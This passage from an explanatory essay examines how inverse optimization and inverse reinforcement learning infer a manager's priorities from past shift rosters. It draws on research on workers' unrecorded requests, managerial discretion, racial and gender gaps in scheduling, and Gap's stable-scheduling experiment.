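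When the researchers left the limits out, all three weights came out as 1.00. Without them, the planner's decisions look wasteful, because the planner passes up products that would have raised the return. The method reduced this apparent waste by fitting an objective that hardly distinguishes between the three measures. An analyst who took the equal weights literally would think the planner cared equally about all three.

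A similar mistake could make Ana's manager look indifferent. Suppose the records show that Ben could have covered one Saturday for $40. The manager refused because Ben isn't allowed to lock up alone. If nobody entered that rule, the method infers that granting a request is worth at most $40 to the manager, who might have paid $85 for somebody allowed to lock up.

An analyst can tell from a poor fit that something is wrong, but not what. In *Inverse Optimization via Learning Feasible Regions*, Ren, Mohajerin Esfahani and Georghiou (2025) note that the model may be too simple or the data may contain errors. Their method learns the constraints when the objective is already known, but in rostering the objective is the main unknown. Holani and colleagues instead learn a weight for each rule on a list of candidates, so someone still has to think of the rule about locking up.

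Leaving out rules also makes predictions of real decisions less accurate. Holani and colleagues applied the method to delivery routes driven for Amazon, learning from 6,112 routes and testing on 3,072. Drivers tend to finish one group of neighbouring zones before starting the next, even when this isn't the shortest route. On Amazon's measure of the difference between predicted and actual routes, a model based only on distance scored 0.0633. Learning weights for travel between zones reduced this to 0.0571, and adding rules about groups of zones reduced it to 0.0533.

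### Asking real planners about the result

Dixit, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Uncovering expert objectives in production planning via inverse optimization*, tried the method at a Dow chemical plant and then asked an expert planner whether the results made sense. The plant makes eight products in a repeating cycle. After interviewing a planner, the researchers listed seven things planners might care about, such as storage costs, low stocks, regular cycles and idle time. They learned the weights from 70 past plans, using 50 at a time. Several people had made these plans, but the researchers treated the planners as one decision maker. They used the plans as written, not what the plant eventually did, which avoided ORTEC's problem with overwritten rosters.

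Storage cost, the only item on the list with a known price, got a weight of zero. The expert confirmed that planners never calculate it. They control it indirectly by keeping stocks within a target range, so the zero doesn't mean storage costs are unimportant. A learned weight of zero on refused requests could mislead in the same way if a head nurse settles most conflicts in conversation before making the roster.

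The researchers drew 11 conclusions about the planners from the weights and the pattern of prediction errors. The expert agreed with nine and rejected two. One rejected conclusion was that planners pay more attention to stocks at the end of a production run than at the start. When the researchers let the weights vary over the planning period, stocks at the start received more weight than stocks at the end, which matched what the expert had told them.

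The other was that planners carefully balance idle time against stock levels. The expert said planners hardly ever leave the plant idle on purpose. But the past plans contained a few short, unexplained gaps, which the method could reproduce only by keeping the penalty for idle time fairly low. Unexplained refusals in a roster archive would lower the weight on requests in the same way.

The model that produced both rejected conclusions predicted stock levels better than the simpler versions, so the researchers could not have found these errors from its accuracy alone. They also learned separate weights for each product but declined to interpret them. A high penalty for low stock could mean that a product is important, or that its demand forecasts are usually too low. Separate weights for each worker would be just as hard to interpret. A high weight on Ana's requests might reflect favouritism,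 or the manager might know that she asks only when it matters.

### Choices that affect later choices

Ana's manager may refuse her a Saturday off in October to save money for cover in December. A method that considers each week separately would treat this as evidence that the manager puts little value on requests. Inverse reinforcement learning can account for such planning. *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (Ng and Russell, 2000) defines it as extracting a reward function from observed, optimal behaviour. A reward function gives a value to each action in each situation, and the method assumes that the decision maker tries to maximize the total over time. In the shop, the situation might include the money left for cover and who had the previous Saturday off.

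*Apprenticeship learning with prior beliefs using inverse optimization* (Junca and Leiva, 2025) treats this as inverse optimization. The forward problem is to find the best policy, a rule for what to do in every situation, rather than one best roster.

Ng and Russell pointed out that many reward functions fit the same policy. A function that is zero everywhere fits any policy because it makes all policies equally good, as The Gradient's *Learning from humans* explains. Ng and Russell suggested choosing the reward function under which the observed policy outperforms the alternatives by the largest margin. They present this as a heuristic, which excludes the zero function but may not select the decision maker's true reward function.

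Some of the competing reward functions are quite plausible. Rawat and Rust (2026), in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, give a formula that turns any reward function *r* into others that lead to the same behaviour:

*r*′(*s*, *a*) = *r*(*s*, *a*) + β · E[*h*(*s*′)] − *h*(*s*)

Here *s* is the present situation, *a* the action and *s*′ the next situation. *h* is any function that assigns a number to each situation, E is the expected value, and β, a number between 0 and 1, reduces the value of later rewards. The amount added for the next situation in one week cancels the amount subtracted the week after, leaving only the value of *h* at the start, which no decision can change.

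Suppose *h* is the money left in the cover budget. Under *r*, the manager saves money only to pay for cover later, whereas under *r*′ saving it earns an immediate bonus. The manager grants and refuses the same requests either way, so past rosters can't show which function is right. But if the company makes unspent money expire every Friday, a manager who follows *r* has no reason to save and will grant more requests, while software that learned *r*′ may keep refusing them to earn the bonus.

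The ambiguity does little harm if a shop only wants more rosters like the old ones under the same conditions. In *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Abbeel and Ng (2004) showed that a program can perform nearly as well as an expert, as measured by the expert's own reward function, without recovering that function. The ambiguity matters when conditions change, or when somebody interprets the learned weights as what the manager values.

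### Preferences and mistakes

So far the methods have assumed that the manager chooses well, apart from some inconsistency. Many versions of inverse reinforcement learning describe that inconsistency as random variation around the best choice. In Ana's case, the probability that the manager grants a request would be

1 / (1 + e^((*k* − *w*)/σ))

where *k* is the cost of cover, *w* is the value of the request to the manager, and σ sets how erratic the manager is. If *w* is $75 and σ is $10, the manager grants 82% of requests when cover costs $60 and 18% when it costs $90.

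Rawat and Rust point out that economists derived the same formula from a different assumption. In the economists' models, the decision maker always picks the best option but knows things the analyst does not. An odd refusal could be a mistake, or the manager could have known that a large delivery was due. The formula fits both explanations equally well.

Mistakes can also be systematic. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, describe behaviour as the joint product of a person's preferences and the procedure that turns those preferences into actions. They prove that any preferences at all are compatible with any behaviour, given a suitable procedure. At least four kinds of manager would grant Ana's request at $60 and refuse it at $90:

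- one who values the request at $75 and chooses well;
- one who would value it at $150, as Ana does, but underestimates by half how much a refusal hurts her;
- one who has no view on time off and approves any cover that costs less than $75 out of habit;
- one who wants to deny workers their time off but always does the opposite of what would achieve this.

More observations of the manager won't be enough to identify the manager's preferences, because Armstrong and Mindermann's result holds even for an observer who knows what the person would do in every situation. Favoring simple explanations doesn't help either, they argue, because some of the absurd explanations are among the simplest, and reversing both the preferences and the procedure gives an explanation about as simple as the original. Without further assumptions, a program that acts on its inferred preferences could do at least half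 as badly as the worst case.

Armstrong and Mindermann accept that people often agree about what others want and when they are being irrational. They attribute this agreement to shared assumptions about what counts as reasonable, which don't come from observation alone. Those assumptions are enough to dismiss the fourth manager as unbelievable, but a busy person could plausibly be either of the first two, and each calls for different software. A weight of $75 is faithful to the manager's priorities if the manager really values the request at $75, but if the manager is underestimating the harm, the same weight makes permanent a mistake that the manager might want to correct.

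### Narrowing the range

Armstrong and Mindermann call their result "no reason for despair", because modest assumptions combined with enough data may still lead to a useful answer. An analyst can, for example, state beforehand which values are plausible. Ramachandran and Amir (2007) combine prior knowledge with observed actions to get a probability for each possible reward function. Suppose an analyst initially considers every value from $0 to $200 equally likely for Ana's request. If the manager grants one request at $60 and refuses one at $90, the remaining values lie between $60 and $90 and average $75. If the manager instead refuses every request, and the cheapest would have cost $90, the remaining values average $45. That figure comes almost entirely from the analyst's starting assumption, since the data only ruled out values above $90.

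Junca and Leiva start with a prior guess about the costs and look for an answer close to it. For a rostering system, the guess could be weights that nurses and managers had agreed on, so that gaps in the data would not pull the weight on requests towards zero. *Efficient Reward Identification In Max Entropy Reinforcement Learning* (2025) instead assumes that the reward function either changes only occasionally over time or combines a small number of features. The first assumption would not suit a manager who gives requests more or less weight depending on each week's workload.

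Examples of bad decisions also help. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator* (2026) compares imperfect demonstrators with a policy that is known, or assumed, to be much worse. The method then selects the reward function that separates the two as widely as possible. A ward could use a month that everyone consulted agrees was badly rostered as the worse example. The result would depend on who was consulted, since a month that the head nurse remembers as a success may have been miserable for the night staff.

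Observing the same manager under different conditions can narrow the range without such judgements. If a temp agency lowers its prices and the manager starts granting requests that cost $80 to cover, granting a request must be worth at least $80 to the manager. Rawat and Rust cite a proof that observing a person in two sufficiently different environments can identify their reward function up to a constant. The proof assumes that the person's preferences stay the same and that the analyst correctly models how the person chooses, so it doesn't solve the problem of systematic mistakes.

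Another option is to fix the value of one action in advance and measure the others against it. Rawat and Rust warn that this is "far from innocuous", because a wrong value can distort the estimates while the model still fits the behaviour perfectly. Ana's example relies on such an assumption, since it treats a dollar spent on cover as worth one dollar to the manager. If the manager's bonus depends on the wage budget, the manager may give that dollar twice the weight.

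Interviews can provide evidence that rosters can't. An analyst could ask both the manager and Ana how much a refused Saturday costs Ana. If the manager says $75 and Ana says $150, the second explanation becomes more likely, but the manager would still have to say whether knowing Ana's figure would change the decision. Armstrong and Mindermann cite evidence that people's statements about their own values can change with the order of the questions, so these answers also need careful interpretation.

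*Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) concludes that nobody can realistically eliminate these ambiguities, except perhaps in very narrow domains. A shop that can only narrow a weight to between $0 and $90 can still generate a roster at each end of the range and check whether Ana gets her Saturday off in only one of them.

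## Whose choices a past roster records

The range of $60 to $90 in the previous section came from two requests Ana made, her manager's answers, and the price of cover on each day. Most roster files list who worked when but include none of this information.

### From a wish to a file

Suppose Ana wants every Saturday in October off to look after her father. The table shows what happens with one of those Saturdays at a shop that writes requests in a desk diary and overwrites the roster each time it changes.

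| Step | What happens | What stays in the roster file |
|---|---|---|
| Wish | Ana wants all the Saturdays off | Nothing |
| Decision to speak | She fears losing hours, so she decides to ask for only one | Nothing |
| Request | She writes it in the diary | Nothing |
| Answer | The manager agrees, if Ana closes the shop on Sunday | Nothing |
| Published roster | Ana is off on Saturday and closes on Sunday | Both entries, until somebody changes them |
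| Later change | Ben falls ill and the manager calls Ana in on Saturday | The new entry, which replaces the day off |
| Shift worked | Ana works on Saturday and closes on Sunday | Two shifts worked |

The finished file has the same entries for Ana as for a colleague who enjoys weekend work. Software that learned from it would infer that the manager chose Ana for Saturday, although the manager had first agreed to give her that day off. It would treat the Sunday shift as an ordinary assignment, even though Ana had accepted it in exchange for the day off she didn't get.

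*Always "On Duty"* (2020), from the Rutgers Center for Women and Work, reports on five focus groups in New Jersey, each with six to eight women who worked in shops, restaurants and warehouses. Some shop workers requested time off through a phone app, but most participants said that requests went into a desk diary or onto a calendar. They said managers rarely honoured these requests and often rostered people on the days they had asked to have off. Posted rosters changed so often that the women stopped relying on them and confirmed their shifts with the manager in person or by text. One manager kept a woman on the roster after she had resigned, then called to scold her for not coming in. An archive of published rosters would therefore contain some shifts that nobody had agreed to work.

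Some employers keep better records. *Rapport in Organizations* (Adhvaryu, Howell and colleagues, 2023) studies a fast-food chain in Colombia whose files show when each shift was due to start, whether a manager changed it, and whether the worker turned up. After setting the schedule, managers changed about one shift per worker each week, or roughly one in five given the average hours and shift length. Even these files don't show whether the worker had asked for the change.

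Software usually learns from whichever version of the roster the employer happened to keep. Where the system overwrites old versions, as in the Dutch hospital that supplied ORTEC's data, only the last version remains, which records the shifts people actually worked. That version is the most accurate for paying wages but the furthest from what anybody wanted.

### Why workers don't ask

The second row of the table describes the largest loss of information, because a wish that nobody voices can't appear in any later record. Staying silent can be sensible. Suppose Ana values a Saturday off at $150 and thinks there is a 30% chance that her manager will grant it. She also thinks there is a 50% chance that she will lose an eight-hour shift later if she asks, worth $120 in wages. Asking then has an expected benefit of $45 and an expected cost of $60, so she doesn't ask.

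The New Jersey women's reports give this fear some basis. One woman, who worked about 25 hours a week, said that if she called out for a family emergency, her managers would take away a weekend shift to show her that she couldn't. She would lose about eight hours of work, nearly a third of her weekly pay. Another said managers punished people who requested days off by giving them the shifts nobody wanted.

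Such a threat works best when people are short of hours. Half the retail workers surveyed for *Hour Crisis*, the UCLA Labor Center's study of Los Angeles shops, wanted more hours. In the same study, according to the news outlet LAist, 62% said their employers expected "open availability", meaning that managers could roster them at any time of the week.

This expectation also distorts the availability forms that workers fill out. A woman at a large New Jersey store told the Rutgers Center for Women and Work that managers kept returning the form until it listed enough hours. One participant had to be available for about 133 hours a week because her store was open such long hours. Students said managers had called education very important when hiring them, but pressed them for more weekend hours once they submitted their class times.

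Rostering software normally treats availability as a hard constraint, so if Ana marks Saturdays as available under this kind of pressure, giving her a Saturday shift breaks no rule and adds no penalty. Some workers are sincere when they give open availability, since a person who badly needs the money may be glad of any shift, but their forms look the same as those filled in under pressure.

Surveys suggest that workers outside retail often don't ask for what they want either, though these surveys cover longer-term arrangements, such as changed hours, rather than single shifts. *To ask or not to ask?* (Skinner, Cathcart and Pocock, 2016) draws on two large surveys of Australian employees and interviews with some "discontented non-requesters", who were unhappy with their arrangements but did not ask for different ones. In the UK, the union federation TUC (2022) reported that many workers don't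 ask for flexible working because they fear rejection or negative treatment, and that employers deny three in ten requests. The TUC was campaigning for a stronger law at the time.

In research described by Toronto Metropolitan University, women, caregivers and employees with heavy workloads or high stress were the most likely to ask for individual flexibility. But men, white employees, knowledge workers and people in financially secure households were the most likely to get it. Only about 9% of employees had both asked for flexibility and received it.

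A shop can even look generous because some staff don't ask for the days off they want. Suppose ten people want a Saturday off, four of them ask, and the manager grants three requests. The Belgian method of counting violations would give requests a weight of 0.75, because the manager granted three out of four. If all ten had asked and the manager had still granted three, the weight would have been 0.30. The higher weight doesn't help the six who didn't ask, because the software has no requests from them to grant.

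### Hours as gifts and punishments

Managers can also use shifts to influence workers' behavior. In *Despotism on Demand*, Wood describes control at two of the world's largest retailers as combining "flexible discipline" with "schedule gifts". Flexible discipline means punishing workers through their hours, for example by giving them fewer or worse shifts. A schedule gift is a good shift or a welcome change that a worker sees as a kindness from the manager.

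*Powerful times* (Wood, 2018), based on ethnographic research at two retailers, explains why this suits managers. Hours vary from week to week anyway, so workers can't easily tell whether a bad week is a punishment. They therefore have to keep trying to stay in the manager's favour. The gifts create gratitude and a sense of moral obligation, although workers need them only because their schedules are so insecure.

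The New Jersey focus groups gave similar accounts. Managers rarely granted formal requests, so women had to approach them in person, and the women described a culture of favouritism. The longest-serving staff had the best shifts through informal seniority. This discouraged others from leaving bad jobs, because they would have had to start again without seniority and win over a new manager. If warehouse workers employed through temp agencies left early to take a child to the doctor, the company could send them back to the agency, and they would no longer appear on its rosters.

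Neither source shows how common these practices are. Wood studied two companies. The Rutgers researchers recruited participants with help from worker organisations, didn't interview the managers, and relied partly on participants' memories of earlier jobs. But their evidence does show that a recorded shift can have a purpose that has little to do with covering the shop.

That purpose can make the methods in the previous section give wrong results. Suppose Ana's manager pays $80 for cover to give her a Saturday off because she stayed late twice that week. A month later they quarrel, and the manager refuses a request that would have cost $40. Inverse optimization would treat the two decisions as inconsistent and fit a compromise between them, even though the manager followed a fairly consistent rule of rewarding cooperation and punishing defiance. If the manager also cuts Ana's week from 25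 hours to 17, a program that predicts assignments from past ones will learn that 17 hours is normal for her.

### Which workers get the worse schedules

If managers favour people they like or understand, the effects may differ between groups. Storer, Schneider and Harknett (2020), in *What Explains Racial/Ethnic Inequality in Job Quality in the Service Sector?*, looked for such differences in a survey of 32,056 hourly workers at 123 of the largest US retail and food-service firms. The survey, conducted from March 2017 to April 2019, asked about five scheduling problems, including clopenings (working a closing shift and then the next opening shift).

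| Problem | White workers | Non-white workers | Share of the gap linked to having a manager of another race |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shift cancelled at under 24 hours' notice | 13.8% | 18.3% | 13% |
| On-call work | 22.9% | 27.8% | 10% (not statistically significant) |
| Part-time work while wanting more hours | 21.9% | 26.4% | About zero |
| Difficulty getting time off | 24.9% | 28.7% | 21% |
| Clopening | 46.5% | 49.8% | 15% (not statistically significant) |

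Differences in age, education, family situation, local unemployment and similar factors accounted for much of each gap. The researchers also compared workers at the same firm who had a manager of their own race with those who did not. After adjustment for the other factors, cancelled shifts were 1.2 percentage points more common, and difficulty getting time off 1.7 points more common, among workers with a manager of another race.

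These differences are small, and the researchers' model also applies them to white workers. They add to the racial gap because 70% of the non-white workers had a manager of another race, compared with 22% of the white workers. Multiplying that 48-point difference by 1.7 points gives about 0.8 points, roughly a fifth of the gap in getting time off. On a combined scale of all five problems, having a manager of another race accounted for a quarter of the gap for Black workers, and working at firms with worse schedules accounted for another 16%.

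The study can't show that any manager discriminated. It compared people within firms but not within individual stores, so workers with a manager of another race may have been in busier or worse-funded branches. It also surveyed each person only once. The researchers recruited through advertisements on Facebook and Instagram, and only 1.1% of the people who saw one took part, although wages and job tenure in the sample were comparable to those in standard US surveys. The two problems with a clear link to the manager's race were cancelled shifts and refused time off. A manager can often decide these alone, which fits the idea that managers' discretion matters, but Storer and colleagues had not predicted this pattern.

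The National Women's Law Center (2025) cites a US survey in which 41% of employees had little or no control over their schedules. It also reports that Black and Latinx workers have less control over their hours than white workers.

A program can reproduce such gaps without data on anyone's race. If it learns each person's usual pattern, and some people's shifts were cancelled more often because of who managed them, it will propose fewer shifts for those people.

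The Colombian fast-food study has a stronger design but addresses a different question, whether managers could move workers to where the restaurant needed them. It covers 62 of the chain's 76 restaurants in Colombia. A delivery company began serving them at different times in 2018 and 2019, and the store managers did not control the timing. This let Adhvaryu and colleagues compare restaurants that had just joined the service with those that had not yet joined. Delivery orders came mostly in the late afternoon and evening, when the restaurants were already busy.

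In response, managers moved workers from the overstaffed breakfast period to the evening, without hiring significantly more people. The number of workers whose usual starting time changed more than doubled. Sales rose by 4.7% on average, but the rise was 6.4% in restaurants where managers and crew had a similar gender mix and 2.3% where the share of men was at least 25 percentage points higher among managers than among the crew. Workers of the same gender as most of their managers were also more than twice as likely as other workers to have their usual starting time changed.

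The researchers attribute the difference to better communication. In a 2023 survey of 117 managers from these restaurants, 83% of managers in the male-heavy group said they acted without consulting workers, compared with about 56% in the balanced group. Managers of balanced restaurants also reported that their staff could work at more of the kitchen and counter stations, which makes people easier to reassign.

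This evidence comes from one company, and nobody assigned managers to restaurants at random. The survey took place about four years after the events, by which time some managers had left. Sales and schedule changes are also poor measures of fairness. A worker who was moved from breakfast to dinner may have agreed happily or felt unable to refuse, though the researchers found no significant rise in absences or resignations.

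Similar restaurants with the same kind of demand had different rosters depending on who managed whom. A program trained on a male-heavy restaurant's rosters might treat the breakfast staff as unable to work evenings, even though nobody had discussed evening work with them.

### What schedulers know

The scheduler's record still has value because schedulers know things about their staff that aren't written on any form. Some of the oddest patterns in a roster exist for good reasons.

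In the Colombian restaurants, a typical worker was certified for only four or five of the 37 stations, so the manager had to choose people whose combined skills covered the whole kitchen. Managers also had to know who had university classes, who took children to school, and who felt unsafe travelling after dark. They learn other things by watching people work. Equitable Growth's *New research explains how better-quality work schedules increase U.S. retail workers' productivity* describes an experiment at the US clothing chain Gap, where a store manager explained that somebody who works every Tuesday knows which signs to put up for that day's promotion. Past schedules would show only that this person always works on Tuesdays.

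Some unwritten rules protect people. Suppose Ana told her manager in confidence that a colleague was harassing her, and the manager has kept them on separate shifts ever since. Neither filed a request. Software that relied only on requests and availability forms would eventually put them on the same shift. If it learned from past rosters, it might keep them apart without anyone having to explain why.

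But a protective habit and an unfair one can look the same. In the Colombian data, the share of women among those starting a shift drops sharply after sunset. Managers may have respected women's wish to be home before dark, or some may have assumed that every woman had this wish and given men evening shifts that some women may have wanted. A program that learned the pattern would apply it to women who want evening shifts as well as those who don't.

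Other patterns reflect laws or budgets rather than the scheduler's judgement. Colombian law forbids shifts shorter than five hours, so a restaurant that needs extra people for a two-hour rush must also employ them when it is quiet. The overstaffed breakfasts were partly a result of this rule. In the US, company labour budgets limit what retail managers can do, and some managers learn only shortly beforehand how many staff hours they will have for the month. When Ana's manager refuses to pay $90 for cover, the decision may have been made by whoever set the budget.

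A scheduler could preserve much of this knowledge by noting a reason beside unusual assignments, even one as vague as "keep these two apart". Without these notes, a person reviewing the learned rules can't tell which habits to keep.

### How a habit becomes a rule

Once the software starts making decisions, its own choices enter the archive. Suppose it begins with the manager's two decisions from the previous section and chooses $60, the lowest value that fits them. Ana then asks for a Saturday off that would cost $65 to cover, and the software refuses because that is more than $60. Later it refuses another request that would cost $62.

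If the company retrains the software on all four decisions without noting who made them, the inferred range shrinks:

| Decision | Made by | Range inferred afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Granted at $60 | Manager | $60 or more |
| Refused at $90 | Manager | $60 to $90 |
| Refused at $65 | Software | $60 to $65 |
| Refused at $62 | Software | $60 to $62 |

The company now appears to know almost exactly what a Saturday off is worth to the manager, although the manager has said nothing new. A manager willing to pay $85 would have granted both later requests, which would have made the range $65 to $90.

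The starting value determines where the range ends up. If the software had started at $75, it would have granted the request at $65 and refused one at $80, and retraining would have given a range of $65 to $80. Further retraining would keep narrowing the range around the value the software was using. Choosing the smallest weight that fits therefore becomes a lasting policy of refusing whenever the evidence is unclear, even though it looked like a cautious way to handle missing evidence.

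The usual measure of fit would not reveal the problem. In the earlier example with four inconsistent decisions, the best weights left a total loss of $10, or $2.50 per decision. If the software uses one of those weights to make 16 more decisions, the new decisions fit perfectly and the average loss falls to $0.50. The model then looks five times more accurate, even though the manager is as inconsistent as before.

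This can get worse if Ana stops asking after several refusals, because a report on the software would then show fewer refused requests.

The manager could interrupt the process by changing the roster. Granting the $65 request by hand would show that the manager values it at $65 or more. But a manager with a hundred assignments to approve may not notice one refusal, or may assume the software had a reason for it. An assignment the manager left alone is therefore much weaker evidence of the manager's preferences than one the manager made.

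The simplest protection is to label every decision as made by a person, changed by a person, or made by the software and left alone, and to keep the last kind out of the training data. In Ana's case, this restores the range of $60 to $90. Labeling has to start on the first day, because nobody can reliably add labels later to a mixed archive like that of the Kagoshima nursing home. But labels can't stop the remaining evidence from going out of date. After a few years, it may consist only of decisions by a manager who has since moved to another store.

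The company therefore also needs people to make new decisions. The software could grant requests that cost less than $60 to cover, refuse those above $90, and pass everything in between to the manager. Each decision would give real evidence for narrowing that range, and a decision about a request costing $75 would halve it. The manager should decide before seeing what the software would have done, because otherwise they may just copy it.

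These answers would still describe only what Ana's day off is worth to the manager. To learn that it is worth $150 to Ana, someone has to ask her or record her requests and swaps. She is more likely to answer honestly if the person asking doesn't also decide how many hours she gets.

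## What retail studies show about managers' scheduling decisions

In a typical retail chain, head office sets the staffing budget before the store manager sees a draft schedule, and that budget limits what the manager can spend on cover.

### From sales forecast to published schedule

Williams, Lambert and colleagues (2018), in *Stable Scheduling Increases Productivity and Sales*, describe the usual sequence in retail, which the clothing chain Gap also followed:

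1. The finance department takes a store's sales or customer numbers from the same week of the previous year and adjusts them for business trends, the weather and other factors.
2. Finance or another head-office department converts this forecast into a number of working hours, which becomes the store's labour budget.
3. Scheduling software divides the hours among the staff. Full-time workers get theirs first, and part-timers get the rest according to their availability. Part-timers usually offer more hours than the store needs, so the software spreads the work thinly over many people.
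4. The store manager edits the proposed schedule.
5. The manager publishes it, and often changes it again afterwards.

Head office's cost target enters the process at the second step and affects the manager's edits at the fourth. At Gap, an email to the whole district highlighted in red the stores that had gone over their budgeted hours, and the budget counted in managers' performance reviews. At another retailer, 83% of store managers said it was very important to stay within the hours budget, while 60% said the same about having the right mix of skills in the store.

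Suppose head office expects Ana's shop to sell $50,000 next week and allows one hour of work for every $125 of sales, the average in the Gap stores. The shop gets 400 hours. Giving Ana her Saturday off would take five extra hours, or $75 in wages, because Ben can only replace her if somebody else stays to lock up. The manager agrees. A few weeks later, head office cuts every budget by 5% to meet a quarterly profit target, a practice that Marshall Fisher of the Wharton School has criticized. The shop now gets 380 hours, and the manager refuses an identical request. An analyst who doesn't know about the cut will conclude that the manager is inconsistent or cares less about Ana's time than before.

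Williams and colleagues point out that the cut can also reduce the next year's budget, because a store with too few staff sells less and finance bases its next forecast on those sales. If Ana's shop sells only $48,500 that week, it will start the next year with 388 hours, even if just as many customers would have bought something from a full team. One year's shortage can therefore become the next year's normal staffing level even before anyone trains software on the schedules.

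Changes in customer traffic explained only 30% of the variation in weekly payroll hours at Gap, although retailers often attribute unstable schedules to changing customer demand. An earlier study had found the same share at a different retailer. Gap's store managers mostly blamed head office for the rest of the variation. One expected a delivery of 250 boxes and received 11. Another had four days' notice of a visit by company leaders and added 100 to 150 hours of work to prepare. A third spent 70 hours preparing for a visit that never happened. Head office also moved promotions after managers had published their schedules, so staff had to change signs and displays at short notice.

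The 30% comes from payroll and traffic data, but the explanation for the other 70% comes from interviews with people who had reason to complain about head office. The interviewees also mentioned staff who called in sick or had exams. Farkas (2025) found in *The Economic Incidence of Schedule Unpredictability in Hourly Work* that unpredictable schedules are also widespread at thousands of small US food, drink and retail businesses, where a distant head office is a less likely cause.

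High staff turnover can also leave placeholder entries in past schedules. A manager quoted in Equitable Growth's *How corporate headquarters could support store managers in providing predictable work schedules* used to enter "new hire" in place of a name, hoping to find someone before that week arrived. Software trained on those schedules could mistake "new hire" for a real employee who is available when nobody else is.

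### Why managers change the software's proposal

Managers often change these proposals. Williams and colleagues cite research at another retailer where store managers edited 70% of schedules. That figure doesn't show how extensive the edits were, since a schedule may count as edited if a single shift changes. Indeavor's *Workforce Analytics*, a page from a workforce software supplier, cites a Harvard Business School study in which AI-generated schedules needed "massive human correction at scale". This summary is weak evidence because it is second-hand and Indeavor sells a remedy for the problem.

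At Gap, many managers edited the proposed schedules because the software treated workers as interchangeable. It had data on when people were available, but not on who was good at the till or knew the children's section. One manager wanted the system to keep track of "who I'm plugging in where". Managers also wanted to repeat schedules that had worked, but the software didn't let them copy one week into the next, so they had to override the new proposal by hand.

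Head office initially discouraged managers from making these edits. Some people there blamed the edits on "emotional scheduling", a phrase that software suppliers had promoted. Williams and colleagues argue that the managers had information that head office lacked.

Kwon, Raman and Tamayo (2022) studied such overrides in *Human-Computer Interactions in Demand Forecasting and Labor Scheduling Decisions*. Kwon (2024), in *Essays on Labor Productivity in Retail Stores*, says this research examines how managers can raise a store's labour productivity by overriding an AI tool that forecasts demand and schedules staff. If overrides can do that, a company would be wrong to dismiss them all as sentiment. But productive overrides aren't necessarily good for workers. Stores usually measure labour productivity as sales per hour worked, and a manager can raise that figure by sending a worker home without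 pay on a slow afternoon.

Some overrides are needed only because the software has the wrong information. Kwon, Moreno and Raman (2025) address this problem in a working paper, *The impact of input inaccuracy on leveraging AI tools*, using evidence from labour scheduling. According to Indeavor, the software moves the wrong person to fill a gap if the skills on file are wrong, and it underestimates the risk of being short of staff if absences are missing from the data.

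### One edit with several possible reasons

Suppose the software gives Ana the Tuesday evening shift and her manager gives it to Ben instead. The records show the same edit whatever the reason, but the company should respond differently in each case:

| Reason for the edit | Whom it mainly serves | What the company should do |
|---|---|---|
| Ana has started an evening course, and her availability form is out of date | Ana and the shop | Correct the form |
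| A delivery is due, and only Ben knows how to unpack it | The shop | Add the delivery and Ben's skill to the data |
| Ana asked for the evening off to see her father | Ana | Record a granted request |
| Ana argued with the manager, who wants her to lose the hours | The manager | Keep the edit out of the training data and look into it |

Software that treated these edits alike would learn that Ben suits Tuesday evenings better than Ana. If the manager made the change because of her course, that rule works until the course ends. If she only wanted one evening with her father, the software may take away later Tuesday shifts whose pay she needs. If the manager was punishing her, the software keeps her off Tuesday evenings even after the manager has forgotten the argument.

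Learning from corrections to bad data can also create new errors. Suppose the sales forecast leaves out a regular Saturday delivery, so the manager adds ten hours every Saturday, and the software learns to add them itself. If head office then corrects the forecast, the software will add ten hours to a schedule that already has enough, and the manager will have to remove them.

Some edits that help workers don't look helpful in the records. One Gap manager felt unable to ask staff to come in at 2 a.m. to deal with a shipment, so the manager did the work alone. The schedule would show only a manager working at 2 a.m., which software could wrongly treat as a preference or a convenient source of cheap labour.

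Asking managers to give a reason for each edit would separate many of these cases, although they are unlikely to admit that an edit was a punishment. A company can check some of the reasons itself by correcting the availability form or the forecast and seeing whether the manager stops making the edit. If so, the edit was probably making up for wrong data; otherwise, the manager had some other reason.

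### The Gap experiment

Between November 2015 and August 2016, Gap let researchers test more stable schedules in 28 stores around San Francisco and Chicago. If managers' usual schedules were already the best the stores could achieve, the change should have cost the company money. Nineteen stores adopted a package of changes, and nine served as a comparison. The researchers assigned 25 of the stores at random. The other three had helped develop the package and kept it.

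Gap had already introduced two weeks' notice and abolished on-call shifts in all its US stores in October 2015, so the comparison stores had these improvements too. The package added five more:

- standard starting and finishing times for shifts;
- core schedules, which gave people similar days and times from week to week;
- a "soft guarantee" of at least 20 hours a week for some part-time workers;
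- an app that let workers swap shifts without involving a manager;
- extra staff at regular times in 13 of the 19 stores, where the researchers' analysis suggested that more staff would increase sales. Head office paid for these hours.

The scheduling software kept producing the same kind of proposal, so managers who followed the package usually had to override part or all of the proposed schedule. Schedules became more stable only because managers made these overrides.

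Schedules became modestly more stable. With the package, a part-timer with 16 scheduled shifts a month could expect about ten of them at the same time of day, instead of nine. In weeks with the package, 41% of shifts started or finished at least 15 minutes away from the published time, compared with 46% in weeks without it. In a survey that about half the workers answered, 75% of respondents in the 19 stores said they had some input into which days they worked, compared with 66% in the comparison stores.

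Only a few workers got more hours. The 77 part-timers with the soft guarantee went from an average of 21 hours a week to 26, but the average worker gained no hours, and about half the part-timers in both groups still wanted more. A company could therefore make its schedules more stable without giving workers more hours, one of the things they most commonly want.

*Doing Well by Doing Good*, a 2022 journal article by Kesavan, Lambert and colleagues, reports that productivity rose by 5.1%, as sales rose by 3.3% and labour fell by 1.8%. This is an intent-to-treat estimate, which counts every store assigned to the package, however closely its manager followed it. Equitable Growth reports that productivity rose by 16.4% in models that accounted for how far stores adopted the changes. The lower figure is the better guide to what happens when a company asks busy managers to change their habits,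 because some managers won't change them.

The labour saving came from better punctuality, not from scheduling people for fewer hours. According to Equitable Growth, workers with steadier schedules arrived late less often, so their colleagues had less need to stay on or skip breaks to fill in. In related research included in Kwon's dissertation, Kwon and Raman argue that inconsistent schedules increase lateness and absence. A manager who changes shifts to match demand more closely may lose some of the benefit when people turn up late.

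### Two figures for the same sales

The first report on the experiment, by Williams and colleagues, gave a sales increase of 7%, much larger than the journal article's 3.3%. According to *What Happened When a Retailer Randomized Stable Scheduling?*, a review by the scheduling software company Soon, the 7% is a median across the stores with the package, while the 3.3% is an average effect. A few stores with unusually small or large changes have little influence on a median.

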